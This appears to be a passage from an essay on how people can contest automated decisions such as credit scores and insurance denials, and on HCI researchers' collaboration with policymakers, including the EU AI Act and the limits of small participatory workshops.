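| Room for a new case | The judge can record that surgery explains a missed hearing and set the score aside |
| Follow-up | The insurer phones the patient two weeks after it stops paying |
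| A shared channel for complaints | Banks that buy the same credit score send complaints about it to one body |
| A say in withdrawal | A panel of affected people can order an independent review of the system |

Alkhatib and Bernstein also suggest showing people anonymised cases that the software treats as similar to theirs. If the bank showed the plasterer five such cases, all from applicants in business for less than a year, the plasterer could point to twelve years of steady work. They recommend that someone uninvolved in the original decision handle the appeal, and that organisations have a set procedure for redress, such as compensation for lost income.

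Follow-up need not cost much. If an insurer stops paying for 1,000 patients a month and phones each one for 20 minutes, the calls take about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The calls could reveal falls and unpaid bills missing from the insurer's records. Phoning a random tenth of the patients would cost less and still show how patients generally fared, but would miss most of those who need help.

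A shared channel for complaints would help people find errors that no single organisation can see. If 40 self-employed people complain to ten banks, each bank may receive only four and treat them as unimportant. A body that received all 40 could notice that every bank had used the same score.

Giving affected people a veto over a system would be harder to justify, because they may want different things. Parents under investigation might want to abolish a screening tool that protects some children. It seems a reasonable compromise to let a panel order an independent review and let the reviewer suspend the system.

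### Joining design and policy

Designers cannot impose most of these requirements on a bank or an insurer. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration*, argue that HCI researchers should treat policy as a central part of their subject. They define policy broadly, to include laws, company rules and the ways people write and apply both. For example, to get better diagnoses from an AI system, a hospital may need to change the software and its doctors' working practices together, while lawmakers change the malpractice rules. Similarly, a better interface for an insurer's physicians will help little if the insurer allows them two minutes per patient.

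Some HCI researchers have influenced policy. Lorrie Cranor led the drafting of privacy regulations at the US Federal Trade Commission. Colin Gray's work on deceptive web design influenced the DETOUR Act, a bill that Congress had not passed when Yang and colleagues wrote. Other researchers redesigned the US Postal Service's manual, which changed how small businesses could use postal services and reduced their legal burden.

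These examples are encouraging, but they concern privacy, web design and post. In the project closest to the defendant's case, a researcher named Jin worked with legal professionals on criteria for evaluating an algorithm in the US criminal legal system. Agreeing on criteria is only a first step towards changing a bail decision.

Yang and colleagues searched for reports of how such collaborations worked and found very few. They then held a workshop in 2023 with 57 researchers and practitioners, and used the more than 60 papers it produced as further evidence. Research's influence on policy is hard to trace because laws and policy documents seldom cite academic work. For instance, they suspect that HCI research affected Facebook's moderation policies, since many HCI scholars had worked on moderation at the company, but they could not verify this.

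Policymakers also tend to want evidence about large populations, while HCI researchers often study a few people in one setting. Yang and colleagues suggest that researchers say how widely a problem is likely to apply, and whether solving it would require different legal principles, new wording or better enforcement. Researchers could also compare places with different laws, as they could when US states adopted data breach laws one by one between 2002 and 2018. Once Colorado's notice requirements take effect, researchers could compare how often people challenge decisions there and in neighbouring states.

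Another method is what the computer scientist Kirkham calls "research through litigation". Kirkham spent seven years bringing cases to courts and tribunals to learn how the law works in practice, and changed the law several times. As the nH Predict patients have found, lawsuits can produce company correspondence and expert testimony that researchers would rarely get by asking. But few people who are refused loans can afford to bring a lawsuit.

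Laws can also create work for HCI researchers. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) examined the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which required testing, human oversight and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and argued that HCI methods could help companies comply. The draft defined the "user" as the organisation operating the system, so in lending the user was the bank, not the loan applicant. The final act calls the bank a deployer and adds the right to an explanation. The paper is not evidence that HCI research shaped the law. Yang and colleagues likewise observe that policy has more power over design than the reverse.

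### Small samples, burdens and the limits of design

Workshops with 35 or 83 people can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If a problem affects 5% of people, a random group of 35 has an 83% chance (1 − 0.95³⁵) of including someone affected. If it affects 1%, the chance is only about 30%. Real participants are not a random sample, and people too ill, busy or ashamed to attend will be missing. It therefore makes sense to use workshops to discover problems, then surveys or organisations' records to estimate how many people they affect.

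Taking part can also hurt the people researchers want to help. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny screening tool, cites work arguing that taking data from communities and using it in statistical tools can be dehumanising and traumatic. Researchers can reduce the burden by paying participants and starting with complaints people have already written. They can also work with advocates who know many cases, although an advocate may not want the same things as the people they represent.

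Participants may give up several evenings and then learn that the agency has already bought the software. An organisation can make participation more meaningful by stating in advance which findings would lead it to change or abandon the system, and publishing its response to them. Even then, it may ignore advice that would cost too much to follow. The parents and teachers in St. Paul succeeded by organising against the algorithm rather than helping to design it.

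Some harms come mainly from laws or financial incentives. An insurer saves money on every day of care it does not pay for. Better design would not change that, and it would not have changed the repayment rules in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Critical HCI researchers can reply that they also study laws and incentives, and that asking whether a system should exist brings these into the discussion. That is a good reply, but researchers can identify an unfair deadline without being able to change it. The insurer could send its notice a week before coverage ends instead of two days, but it has little reason to do so unless the government requires it.
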